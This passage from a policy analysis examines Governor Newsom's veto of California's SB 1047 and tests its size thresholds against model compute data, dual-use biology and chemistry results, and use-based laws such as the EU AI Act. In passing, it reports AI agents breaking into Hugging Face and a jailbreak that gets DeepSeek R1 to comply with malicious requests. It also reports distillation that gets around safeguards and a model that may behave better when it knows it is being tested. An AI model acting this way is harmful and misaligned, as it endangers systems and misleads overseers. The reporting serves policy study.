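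When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, his office promised that it would create no new obligations for startups or for businesses that bought AI products. Some startups and researchers remained worried, so Wiener added the $100 million cost test to the compute test. Calvin estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the training cost, or less than $10 million for a $100 million model. For a university group that trained a model for $200,000, the same percentage would be less than $20,000, which would hardly pay for a yearly outside audit.

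After the veto, the journalist Kelsey Piper said there were very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping it easy for startups and small businesses to enter the market. SB 1047 had focused on frontier models, where the economist Samuel Hammond thought the risk was greatest, and now the governor wanted a law covering models of every size. Hammond predicted that the bill's opponents would regret having refused the narrow version. His argument depends partly on the largest models being the riskiest, while Piper's would hold even if compute were useless as a measure of danger.

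Mowshowitz expected rules based on use to fall hardest on the small companies and academics that SB 1047 exempted, because they would become deployers with their own duties. Dean Ball, a policy writer, had already seen an example in California, where one of Newsom's executive orders required companies that wanted state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. A use-based law could exempt small deployers, but it would then need a size threshold too.

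Opponents doubted that the thresholds would protect small companies for long. The investor Ben Horowitz, quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, thought it was a mistake to assume that only a handful of big companies would make the most capable models. The growth forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* partly supports this view, although one company can make many models and SB 1047 also had a cost test. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that the cost test would penalize companies for investing early, because compute prices were falling quickly and later competitors would pay less.

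Calvin took more seriously the worry that startups would suffer indirectly if large developers stopped publishing the models that startups build on. He answered that a developer could still publish any model that cost less than $100 million to train, and that the best model under that limit would get much better every year.

The small-developer argument doesn't dispute any premise of the governor's case about danger. It adds a second aim, keeping regulatory costs low for the developers least able to pay, which the governor's demand to assess risk "regardless of these factors" omits. But a company's revenue is a better measure for that aim than its model's compute. SB 53, Wiener's 2025 successor bill, kept a compute threshold and added an annual revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators first set the revenue threshold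 at $100 million, then raised it to $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis.

### Some coverage or none

SB 1047's defenders replied that even if Newsom was right that the bill would have missed some dangerous models, this was no reason to leave the others unregulated. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely summarized the veto's logic by asking whether the state should regulate neither large nor small models if both can be risky. Michael Cohen, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested starting with rules for bigger models and amending the law later to cover more.

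Wiener had made a similar point before the veto. In August 2024 he answered a letter from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, who objected that SB 1047 neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener said the bill focused on the largest models intentionally, because they had the greatest potential for both benefit and harm. He also explained that California's legislature usually considers proposals one at a time and rarely expects one bill to solve a whole problem. About 30 other AI bills were still before the legislature. One of them, AB 2930, would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools, which is close to Newsom's concern with critical decisions.

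Newsom himself accepted partial regulation of AI in another bill. That year he signed SB 1120, which set rules for health insurers that use AI when reviewing whether to cover a patient's care. It did not apply to employers or lenders that use AI to make equally important decisions.

Supporters of this argument accept that the thresholds were under-inclusive but deny that a law with gaps is worse than no law. The argument does not address the objection that the bill was over-inclusive, since gaps in a law do not reduce the burden it places on harmless uses of large models. It also compares SB 1047 with no law, while Newsom was comparing it with a better law he hoped to sign later. Whether the veto was reasonable on this point therefore depends on how likely that better law was and what might happen while California waited.

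### The risk of false assurance

Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" answers the partial-coverage argument. A law that misses too much could be worse than no law if the public or its officials misunderstood what it covers and stopped looking for danger elsewhere. Newsom gives no evidence that they would, but the worry is reasonable because few voters read a law's definitions.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Calvin, raised the more practical concern that supporters might use up limited political will on a bill whose design proved wrong within a year. Calvin replied that political support is more like a muscle, which grows with use. Wiener had recently passed a bill on car break-ins, a much simpler subject, after introducing it at least three times.

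Wiener's office responded that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only voluntary promises. In its statement, the office briefly objected that Newsom had faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much, but it did not defend the thresholds in detail. Neither does Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), which attributes the veto to the influence of the technology industry.

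Assessing models directly can create false assurance too. Heim and Koessler warn that capability tests may seem more complete than they are, leading a regulator who sees good results to underestimate the need for further study. Newsom's preferred approach would face the same problem.

Calvin gave the fullest defence of the gap in the bill's coverage. He agreed that there would be important "false negatives", or dangerous models the bill missed. But he argued that if anyone could train an extremely dangerous model for $10,000, it would spread regardless of California's liability law, so a state should aim its law at projects expensive enough for the law to influence them. He called this a bet on a future in which danger comes from very large, expensive systems and better algorithms improve efficiency by a single-digit multiple each year. If efficiency suddenly improved 10,000-fold, he said,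 the bill would not do much.

The $10,000 example is persuasive, but $10,000 is far below $100 million. A company that spends $20 million on a model has investors, lawyers and probably customers in California, so state law can influence it. Calvin's reasoning justifies some minimum cost, but not the $100 million in the bill. The future he was betting on also creates a problem for that threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that cost $100 million to train in one year would cost about $11 million two years later and less than $4 million the year after that. Calvin reassured open-source developers that models excluded from the bill would become extremely powerful, which is the same gap that worried Newsom.

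Pistillo and Villalobos record that an earlier draft of SB 1047 also covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A later model could therefore have been covered even if it used far less compute. The final version dropped this clause. This gave startups certainty that the bill did not apply to them, but the bill lost its main way to cover smaller models as their performance caught up.

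## How well compute and cost identify dangerous models

Without the clause on equivalent performance, SB 1047's coverage depended on two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million. If Newsom's complaint about small models is right, dangerous models will appear below those thresholds. By December 2026, developers had published enough about their models to test this prediction.

### What 10^26 operations cost

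The cost of a training run depends on how many useful operations each chip completes per second and on what an hour of chip time costs. As an illustration, suppose a chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million, and the model exceeds both of SB 1047's thresholds. At $1 an hour, it costs $69 million, so the bill would not have covered the same model even though its compute still exceeds the threshold. The run reaches the bill's $100 million cost threshold at about $1.44 an hour.

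The assumed speed is realistic, if slightly high. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 30.8 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, does the same conversion with more cautious assumptions. It assumes that developers achieve 15 to 35 percent of a similar chip's peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At those speeds and $2 an hour per chip, 10^26 operations cost between $160 million and $375 million.

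Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. It uses chips less efficiently than earlier training does. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed during this stage, so 10^26 operations would cost about $280 million to $1.1 billion. A developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning could spend well over $100 million and stay below 10^26 operations.

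Lower-precision arithmetic has the opposite effect. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles an H100's peak speed, which can halve the cost of each operation. SB 1047 counted operations without regard to precision, so a developer using 8-bit arithmetic could have exceeded the compute threshold but stayed below the cost threshold. Owning cheap chips would not have lowered the cost counted under the bill, which used the average market price of cloud computing. But the developer assessed that average, and the break-even price was so close to ordinary rental prices that a reasonable choice of average could have decided whether the law applied.

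### How quickly a capability becomes cheaper

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on a single capability scale to compare models that had no tests in common. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same performance.

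Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Jerry Han found a lower rate in a much smaller experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They trained small models using combinations of each year's published training methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

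The table applies both rates to a model that first took 10^26 operations, at a constant $2 per chip-hour. All the figures are illustrative.

| Time since the first model | Sixfold yearly gain | 1.9-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 10^26 operations, $139 million | 10^26 operations, $139 million |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 operations, $23 million | 5.3 × 10^25 operations, $74 million |
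| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 operations, $3.9 million | 2.8 × 10^25 operations, $39 million |

At either rate, a capability that was just above SB 1047's thresholds falls below both within a year. One that first took 5 × 10^26 operations would stay above the compute threshold for about eleven months at the faster rate and about two and a half years at the slower one.

Patel and Han's rate is probably too low for the largest models. They used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of SB 1047's threshold, and tested only pretraining. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Davidson gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25.

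That pattern also complicates the sixfold estimate. A method that works only at large scale lets the richest developers build something new, but it may not let a poorer one rebuild last year's model with a sixth of the compute. Ho and colleagues also measured general performance, and the compute needed to train a model that can help with weapons or cyberattacks may fall at a different rate.

Starting in 2027, the state could have lowered the compute threshold, but lowering it below about 7.2 × 10^25 operations would have brought in no more models. That is how much compute $100 million, the bill's cost threshold, buys at $2 per chip-hour. A sixfold yearly gain is within the range Calvin expected when he defended the bill, and it is enough for the fixed cost threshold to exclude the last generation's most capable models within months.

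### What Anthropic disclosed

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so for two years the debate depended on outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, two co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

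Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure on X, adding that many of the models had used considerably less compute. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the research, even if training runs grew little. He warned that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and thought it had already left the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California officials had said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

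McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. If the figure had covered only pretraining, the models' total compute might still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

Anthropic's strongest models may still exceed the threshold. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic releases several small models for each large one. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, using more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, fell below the threshold. These are one forecaster's inferences, and McCandlish had just said that outsiders tended to guess too high.

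Opus 5 topped the intelligence index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 61 points, according to the newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. If Nesov's tentative guess is right, SB 1047 would have exempted what was then the highest-scoring model on that index.

A large developer can do a small training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the illustrative price of $139 million, a run of 10^26 operations would cost 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Some of the rest goes to serving customers. Kaplan also pointed to research experiments and producing artificial training data, as described in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post.

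Kaplan also thought, in the same post, that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. SB 1047 applied its threshold to each model separately, so it could have missed a company that kept every model below the threshold, even if the company's total computing far exceeded it.

### Which models SB 1047 would have covered

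Some developers publish enough information to estimate their training compute. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters used for each token (a piece of text or other data) by the number of training tokens, then by six. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold.

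DeepSeek estimated that the run cost $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. The figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments. The company later reported spending about $294,000 more to turn the base version of V3 into DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers.

The same rule applies to biology models. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, and its partners trained Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA, each a single letter of genetic code. That comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $3 million at the illustrative speed and price. OpenAI gave only the chip time, 2.1 million hours, for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published in August 2025.

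Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison 2025). GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI also estimated that year that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4.

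The next table applies the enrolled bill's original size thresholds to ten models, including some released before the bill would have taken effect. "Calculated" marks an estimate made for this report from published figures, assuming 4 × 10^14 operations per second and $2 per chip-hour where needed.

| Model | Training compute | Computing cost | Covered by SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 (Meta) | $62 million (calculated) | No |
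| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 (calculated) | $5.6 million (DeepSeek's estimate) | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Slightly more than V3 (estimate) | $5.9 million, including V3 (calculated) | No |
| Evo 2 (February 2025) | 2.2 × 10^24 (calculated) | $3 million (calculated) | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Below 10^26 (Anthropic) | A few tens of millions (Anthropic) | No |
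| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $490 million (Epoch AI's estimate) | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 3 × 10^24 (calculated) | $4.2 million (calculated) | No |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Probably less than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | Unknown | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Probably below 10^26 (Nesov's guess) | Unknown | Probably not |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 (figure Nesov supposes) | $420 million (calculated) | Probably |

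Only Grok 4 clearly exceeds both thresholds. Most of the exempt models fall far enough short that no plausible error in the estimates would change their status. But an exempt model supports Newsom's complaint only if it is dangerous, and low compute is not evidence of danger. A model below the thresholds can become dangerous in several ways, and there is a different kind of evidence for each.

### Better training methods

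Reinforcement learning has made models much more capable with little change in pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In the figures that 机器之心 collected, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, and o3's is barely lower at 0.902. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3.

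Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had the same loss figure, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Loss is not the same as compute, and reinforcement learning uses compute of its own. Still, a regulator who judged these models by their pretraining would have ranked several of them in the wrong order. Epoch AI found that progress on its index nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important.

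The evidence of danger is strongest for biology and hacking. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) tests practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions within their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. OpenAI has not published o3's training compute, and outside guesses fall on both sides of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the result is clearer evidence of the effect of better training than of the bill missing a dangerous model.

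Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a clearer case, because Anthropic has confirmed that it was below the threshold. In the company's trials, novices with access to the model wrote better plans for acquiring biological weapons than novices without it, although even the best plans contained mistakes that would have made them fail. Anthropic concluded that there was a substantial chance its next model would need stricter safeguards. A year later, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6, probably also below the threshold, had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which attackers can exploit as well as defenders repair.

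Neither result amounts to a critical harm as SB 1047 defines it, but they suggest that by 2025 some models below the thresholds warranted testing under a safety law.

Smaller models have done less well. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI researchers trained it to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to learn what a well-funded attacker might achieve. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and OpenAI judged that it did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field. In biology, it added little to what other published models could already do.

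The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The best American model it evaluated solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. But when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A somewhat less capable model can therefore be more useful to a criminal if it refuses almost nothing.

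### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by training a small "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek did this when it released R1, using about 800,000 examples to train several small models that other companies had published. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems. The same small model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practice, even though that method used more compute.

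In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) tested the method on dangerous chemistry instead of harmless mathematics. They asked a frontier model with safeguards only for harmless information from neighboring areas of chemistry, then trained an open model on its answers. This training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the open model's original performance on hazardous chemistry tasks and that of an unrestricted frontier model. The safeguards did not prevent this because no single request was dangerous. The effect increased when the answers came from a stronger frontier model and when there were more training examples.

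Recovering 40 percent of the gap still leaves most of it, and answering chemistry questions falls short of making a weapon. Distillation also requires a strong teacher, which someone has to pay to train. SB 1047 would probably have covered many such teachers, and the developer's safety plan would have had to consider what others could do with the model. But the student would have been exempt, because it has its own parameters and so is not a copy of the teacher, and because fine-tuning a model that was not covered could not produce a covered model under the bill.

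### More compute at the time of use

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but users can use more compute afterward, for example by having the model try the same problem many times. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested repeated attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model with published weights. The model solved 15.9 percent of a set of real software problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct solution for 56 percent of them.

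Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, found a similar effect in hacking. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev and colleagues used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Earlier researchers had reported success rates of 29 and 72 percent on the same exercises. Palisade reached 95 percent without training a new model, by using existing OpenAI models with simple tools, better prompts and repeated attempts. The exercises are at high-school level, so the result is stronger evidence of how easily testers underestimate a model than of its ability to attack a power grid.

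Repetition helps most where success is easy to recognize. A hacker knows at once when a break-in has worked and can discard hundreds of failed attempts with little loss. Someone growing a pathogen must wait days or weeks to learn whether a step succeeded, and each failure uses up materials. Repetition therefore worsens the cyber risks in SB 1047's list of critical harms more than the biological ones.

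It is also the hardest for any training threshold to address, because users choose how much to spend, often long after the developer has released the model. SB 1047 partly accounted for this by requiring developers of covered models to consider what other people might do after release. But a model below the thresholds stayed exempt no matter how much computing its users bought.

### Narrow specialization

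The best support for Newsom's own words comes from chemistry and biology, and some of it predates the veto. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described changing their drug-design software to favor toxic molecules instead of penalizing them. In less than six hours on an ordinary company server, it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them. Synthesizing a molecule is harder than designing it, and the software's predictions could be wrong.

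Protein design raises a similar concern. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 toxins and other hazardous proteins, hoping to change their sequences but keep their functions. The screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers improved it, it caught about 97 percent of those most likely to work. The team did not produce the proteins, so they tested the weakness of the screening more than the danger of the redesigned proteins.

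In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues adapted Evo models, including Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people and may be useful against antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but the results show that a model trained with about a fiftieth of SB 1047's compute threshold can design a functioning virus.

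To guard against misuse, the developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data, which made the model poor at working with them. Black and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard and found it easy to remove by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen. It also gained some ability to identify mutations that help the Covid-19 virus evade immunity, but this ability is so far weak, scoring only 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

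Evo 2's compute was about 22 times the 10^23 threshold that the White House set for biological models in 2023. A separate, lower threshold for such models would have covered Evo 2, but SB 1047 had none. It is less clear whether Evo 2 is "equally or even more dangerous" than the largest general models. Using it to design a virus takes expertise and a laboratory, whereas a general model can explain each step to a novice. So far, specialized models have produced the more striking designs, while general models have shown more ability to help people who lack the skills to use specialized ones.

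### Were the missed models "smaller" and "specialized"?

Newsom's phrase fits Evo 2 and the drug-design software well, but not the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which are small only by the bill's measure. They are general-purpose systems from one of the richest companies in the field, and some were among the most capable in the world when they were released.

This second kind of miss is more serious for SB 1047. Its supporters had always conceded that the bill would miss a few specialized tools, and they could say it was meant only for frontier models. But if Anthropic could advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, the threshold had begun to exclude some of the models Wiener wrote the bill to cover. Newsom was right that size would be an unreliable guide, but he described a different failure from the one seen in Anthropic's figures.

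The gap would have been narrower in practice than the table of models suggests. A company with even one covered model would have had a safety protocol, an auditor and whistleblower protections that extended to its other models. If Fable was above the thresholds, Anthropic would have had all of this in 2026, although it would not have had to do the same tests and audits for Opus 4.6. Based on its published figures, DeepSeek would have had none of these duties for V3 or R1.

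Smaller models may also behave worse. Anthropic gave four recent models the same kind of later training, then audited them for misaligned conduct, or conduct their developers don't intend. Scores improved with model size, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. According to 机器之心, Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better as a result. If the pattern holds, a developer limited to small models and heavy reinforcement learning could produce models that are less capable but also less reliable.

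### Do the largest runs still come first?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that new dangers would tend to appear first in the largest training runs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better algorithms help all developers. A small developer can use them to match last year's capabilities at lower cost, while a large one can combine them with more compute to reach new capabilities. A law aimed at the largest runs would therefore give society some warning, and time to prepare defenses, before cheaper models caught up.

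Anthropic's results partly support this. Its larger models usually outscore smaller ones of the same generation, and Fable 5.2, its strongest public model in November 2026, scored 179.4 on the company's index, compared with 177.4 for Opus 5.5. Nesov argued that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably return to using more compute than its predecessor.

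But the lead can be short. Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August 2026, and Opus 5.5, built on a smaller base model, passed it in September. Fable 5.2 then regained the lead. A regulator whose rules reached only the Fable models would have had a few weeks' notice of what a smaller one could do, much less time than an agency needs to write a regulation. (Opus 5.5 may itself have been above 10^26 operations, which would have spared SB 1047 this particular gap.)

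The largest training run has also sometimes failed to produce the most capable model. GPT-4.5 took more compute than GPT-5 but scored well below o3 on Anthropic's index, although o3's pretraining had hardly improved on GPT-4o's. The important new ability in that period was extended reasoning, which came from a change of method. The reply is therefore sound as a tendency, and it gives a legislature good reason to watch the biggest training runs. It gives much less reason to ignore runs below 10^26 operations, because such a run can still be among the largest in its field for the skill it teaches, or come from one of the world's largest developers.

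## Whether large models doing simple tasks need strict rules

Capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations support only one of Newsom's two complaints. His other complaint was that SB 1047 held models above the size thresholds to strict standards even when they performed simple tasks. Whether the bill did this can be checked against its text. The complaint also assumes that danger depends on where and how people use a system, and therefore that a large model doing simple work poses little danger.

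### A retailer's chatbot

Suppose a shoe retailer wants a chatbot that tells customers where their orders are and how to return them. The retailer pays an AI company for access to a covered model, writes a page of instructions and connects the model to its order records.

The chatbot would probably have been a covered model derivative because it combines a covered model with other software, according to the bill text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). This would have given the retailer no duties, but it would have extended the developer's. Because the model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer would have had to protect this copy against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and report safety incidents involving it. If the retailer had downloaded a published model and run it on its own machines, those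 three duties would not have covered its copy, but the developer would still have had to take reasonable care over what derivatives might do.

The retailer would not have had to test the chatbot, register it or tell the state about it. Consumer and privacy laws would still have applied to the retailer, since the bill left other laws in place.

The retailer might also want to fine-tune the model on its old customer conversations. The bill would have made it a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would reach that threshold after training on 50 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, that is 50 billion conversations, more than any retailer has on file.

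If a thousand more retailers had signed up, the developer would not have needed a thousand more safety protocols, yearly audits and yearly statements of compliance, because these concerned the model. After filing its first statement for the original model, it would not have had to file another for each new derivative. Safety incidents might have become more frequent with more copies in use, but the developer would have had to report only those that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It would not have had to report that a chatbot promised a refund the shop did not offer.

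A few of SB 1047's provisions did consider how a model was used. The bill exempted training and "reasonable evaluation" from the checks required before use or release, and it made an exception where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Developers would also have had to consider whether a full shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Newsom therefore slightly overstated his case when he wrote that the bill took no account of high-risk environments. But none of these provisions would have reduced a developer's duties if its customers used the model for simple tasks.

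### Did the bill restrict functions?

Mowshowitz answers on thezvi that the bill "does not restrict functions at all". He reads it as requiring only that a model be safe to release, after which the developer is "in the clear". The retailer's case supports his first point, because the bill did not ban models from any task or set standards for how well they performed it. A chatbot that gave every customer the wrong delivery date would not have broken the bill's rules.

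His second point goes too far, because the yearly audits, reviews and signed statements would have continued after release. The bill could also have stopped a harmless use indirectly. A developer could not have offered a model to anyone while it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the shoe retailer might have gone without its chatbot because the same model could help someone attack a water system. A full shutdown would have switched off every copy under the developer's control, regardless of its use.

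A developer could perhaps have avoided a complete ban on release. The bill allowed its tests to take safeguards into account, so a company that sold the model only inside a tightly restricted customer-service product could have argued that the remaining risk was reasonable. The developer's choices about deployment would then have affected the outcome, even without an official list of risky uses.

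But a good answer to Mowshowitz is that the developer's fixed duties applied even if every use was trivial. If a company had spent $150 million training a model only to answer shoppers' questions, tested it thoroughly and found nothing dangerous, it would still have had to meet all of those duties, from the safety protocol to the yearly audit. Newsom's sentence is accurate for such a company because the final bill no longer exempted models shown to lack hazardous capabilities.

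Few companies would spend enough to meet the bill's cost threshold on a model that only does simple tasks. Developers usually recover that money by selling a general-purpose model to many kinds of customers. A model that explains a returns policy to a shopper can also write software for someone else, and the bill's duties were aimed at what that other person might do with it. The shopper's harmless question is no reason to relax those duties. A large model that could do *only* harmless things would be different, but the Legislature could have exempted it by restoring the old exemption, which depended on test results rather than deployment context.

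### What the fixed duties might have cost

Suppose a developer that had trained a $100 million model spent $10 million a year on compliance, the upper limit of Calvin's estimate. If the model answered 100 million requests a day, compliance would add about 0.03 cents to each. If it answered only 10 million questions a year, all of them about shoes, compliance would add $1 to each. But training would cost $10 per question in the first year, so compliance would not be the developer's main expense.

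These sums depend on an estimate by a supporter of the bill, and strong security may cost more than he expected. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the security of its training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company described "substantial engineering work" and great cost and delay to its research. The new safeguards also used a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the article, doubted that OpenAI's competitors could absorb such costs as easily.

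OpenAI was securing models with advanced hacking abilities, so its experience is a poor guide to what an ordinary shopping model would need. SB 1047 asked for protections appropriate to a model's risks, which might have allowed weaker protections for a harmless model. But OpenAI's account suggests that delay could matter more than the cost per request. A developer can spread $10 million over billions of requests, but a three-month delay holds up every product waiting for the model, including harmless ones.

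### How a use-based law treats the same chatbot

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems largely by use, as Newsom seemed to want. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) explains that the Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places most of its requirements on high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and the operation of critical infrastructure, as well as AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

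The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, has to manage its risks, check its data, arrange human oversight, secure it, document it and monitor it after sale. The duties for ordinary chatbots are much lighter. The shoe retailer's customers would have to be told that they were talking to a machine, but little else would be required. If the retailer used the same model to rank job applicants, the ranking system would be high-risk. A small ranking program that ran on a laptop would be high-risk too, because the rules for uses do not depend on the size of the model.

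But the Act also regulates general-purpose models separately from their uses. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught European policymakers off guard, according to Chun and colleagues. Because a general-purpose model has no single use to classify, lawmakers responded by adding separate duties for these models, with stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". A model faces the stricter duties by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure. The threshold was reportedly a compromise between negotiators who wanted 10^24 and others who wanted 10^26.

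The EU's duties for very large models apply in addition to its duties for particular uses. A company that sells such a model in Europe may therefore have to meet the model duties even if its customers only use it to help sell shoes. The EU has the kind of list of high-risk uses that Newsom's message suggests, but it also regulates large models regardless of how they are used, which he objected to in SB 1047.

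Colorado's SB 205, enacted in 2024, came closer to regulating uses alone. MultiState (2025) contrasts such laws, which target businesses that deploy AI tools, with Wiener's bills, which target companies that develop the models. SB 205 also gave developers some duties, but these, like the deployers' duties, concerned systems that play a substantial part in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care, which a parcel-tracking chatbot would not have made. As enacted, the law required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, carry out impact assessments, and tell people when such a system was helping to decide about them.

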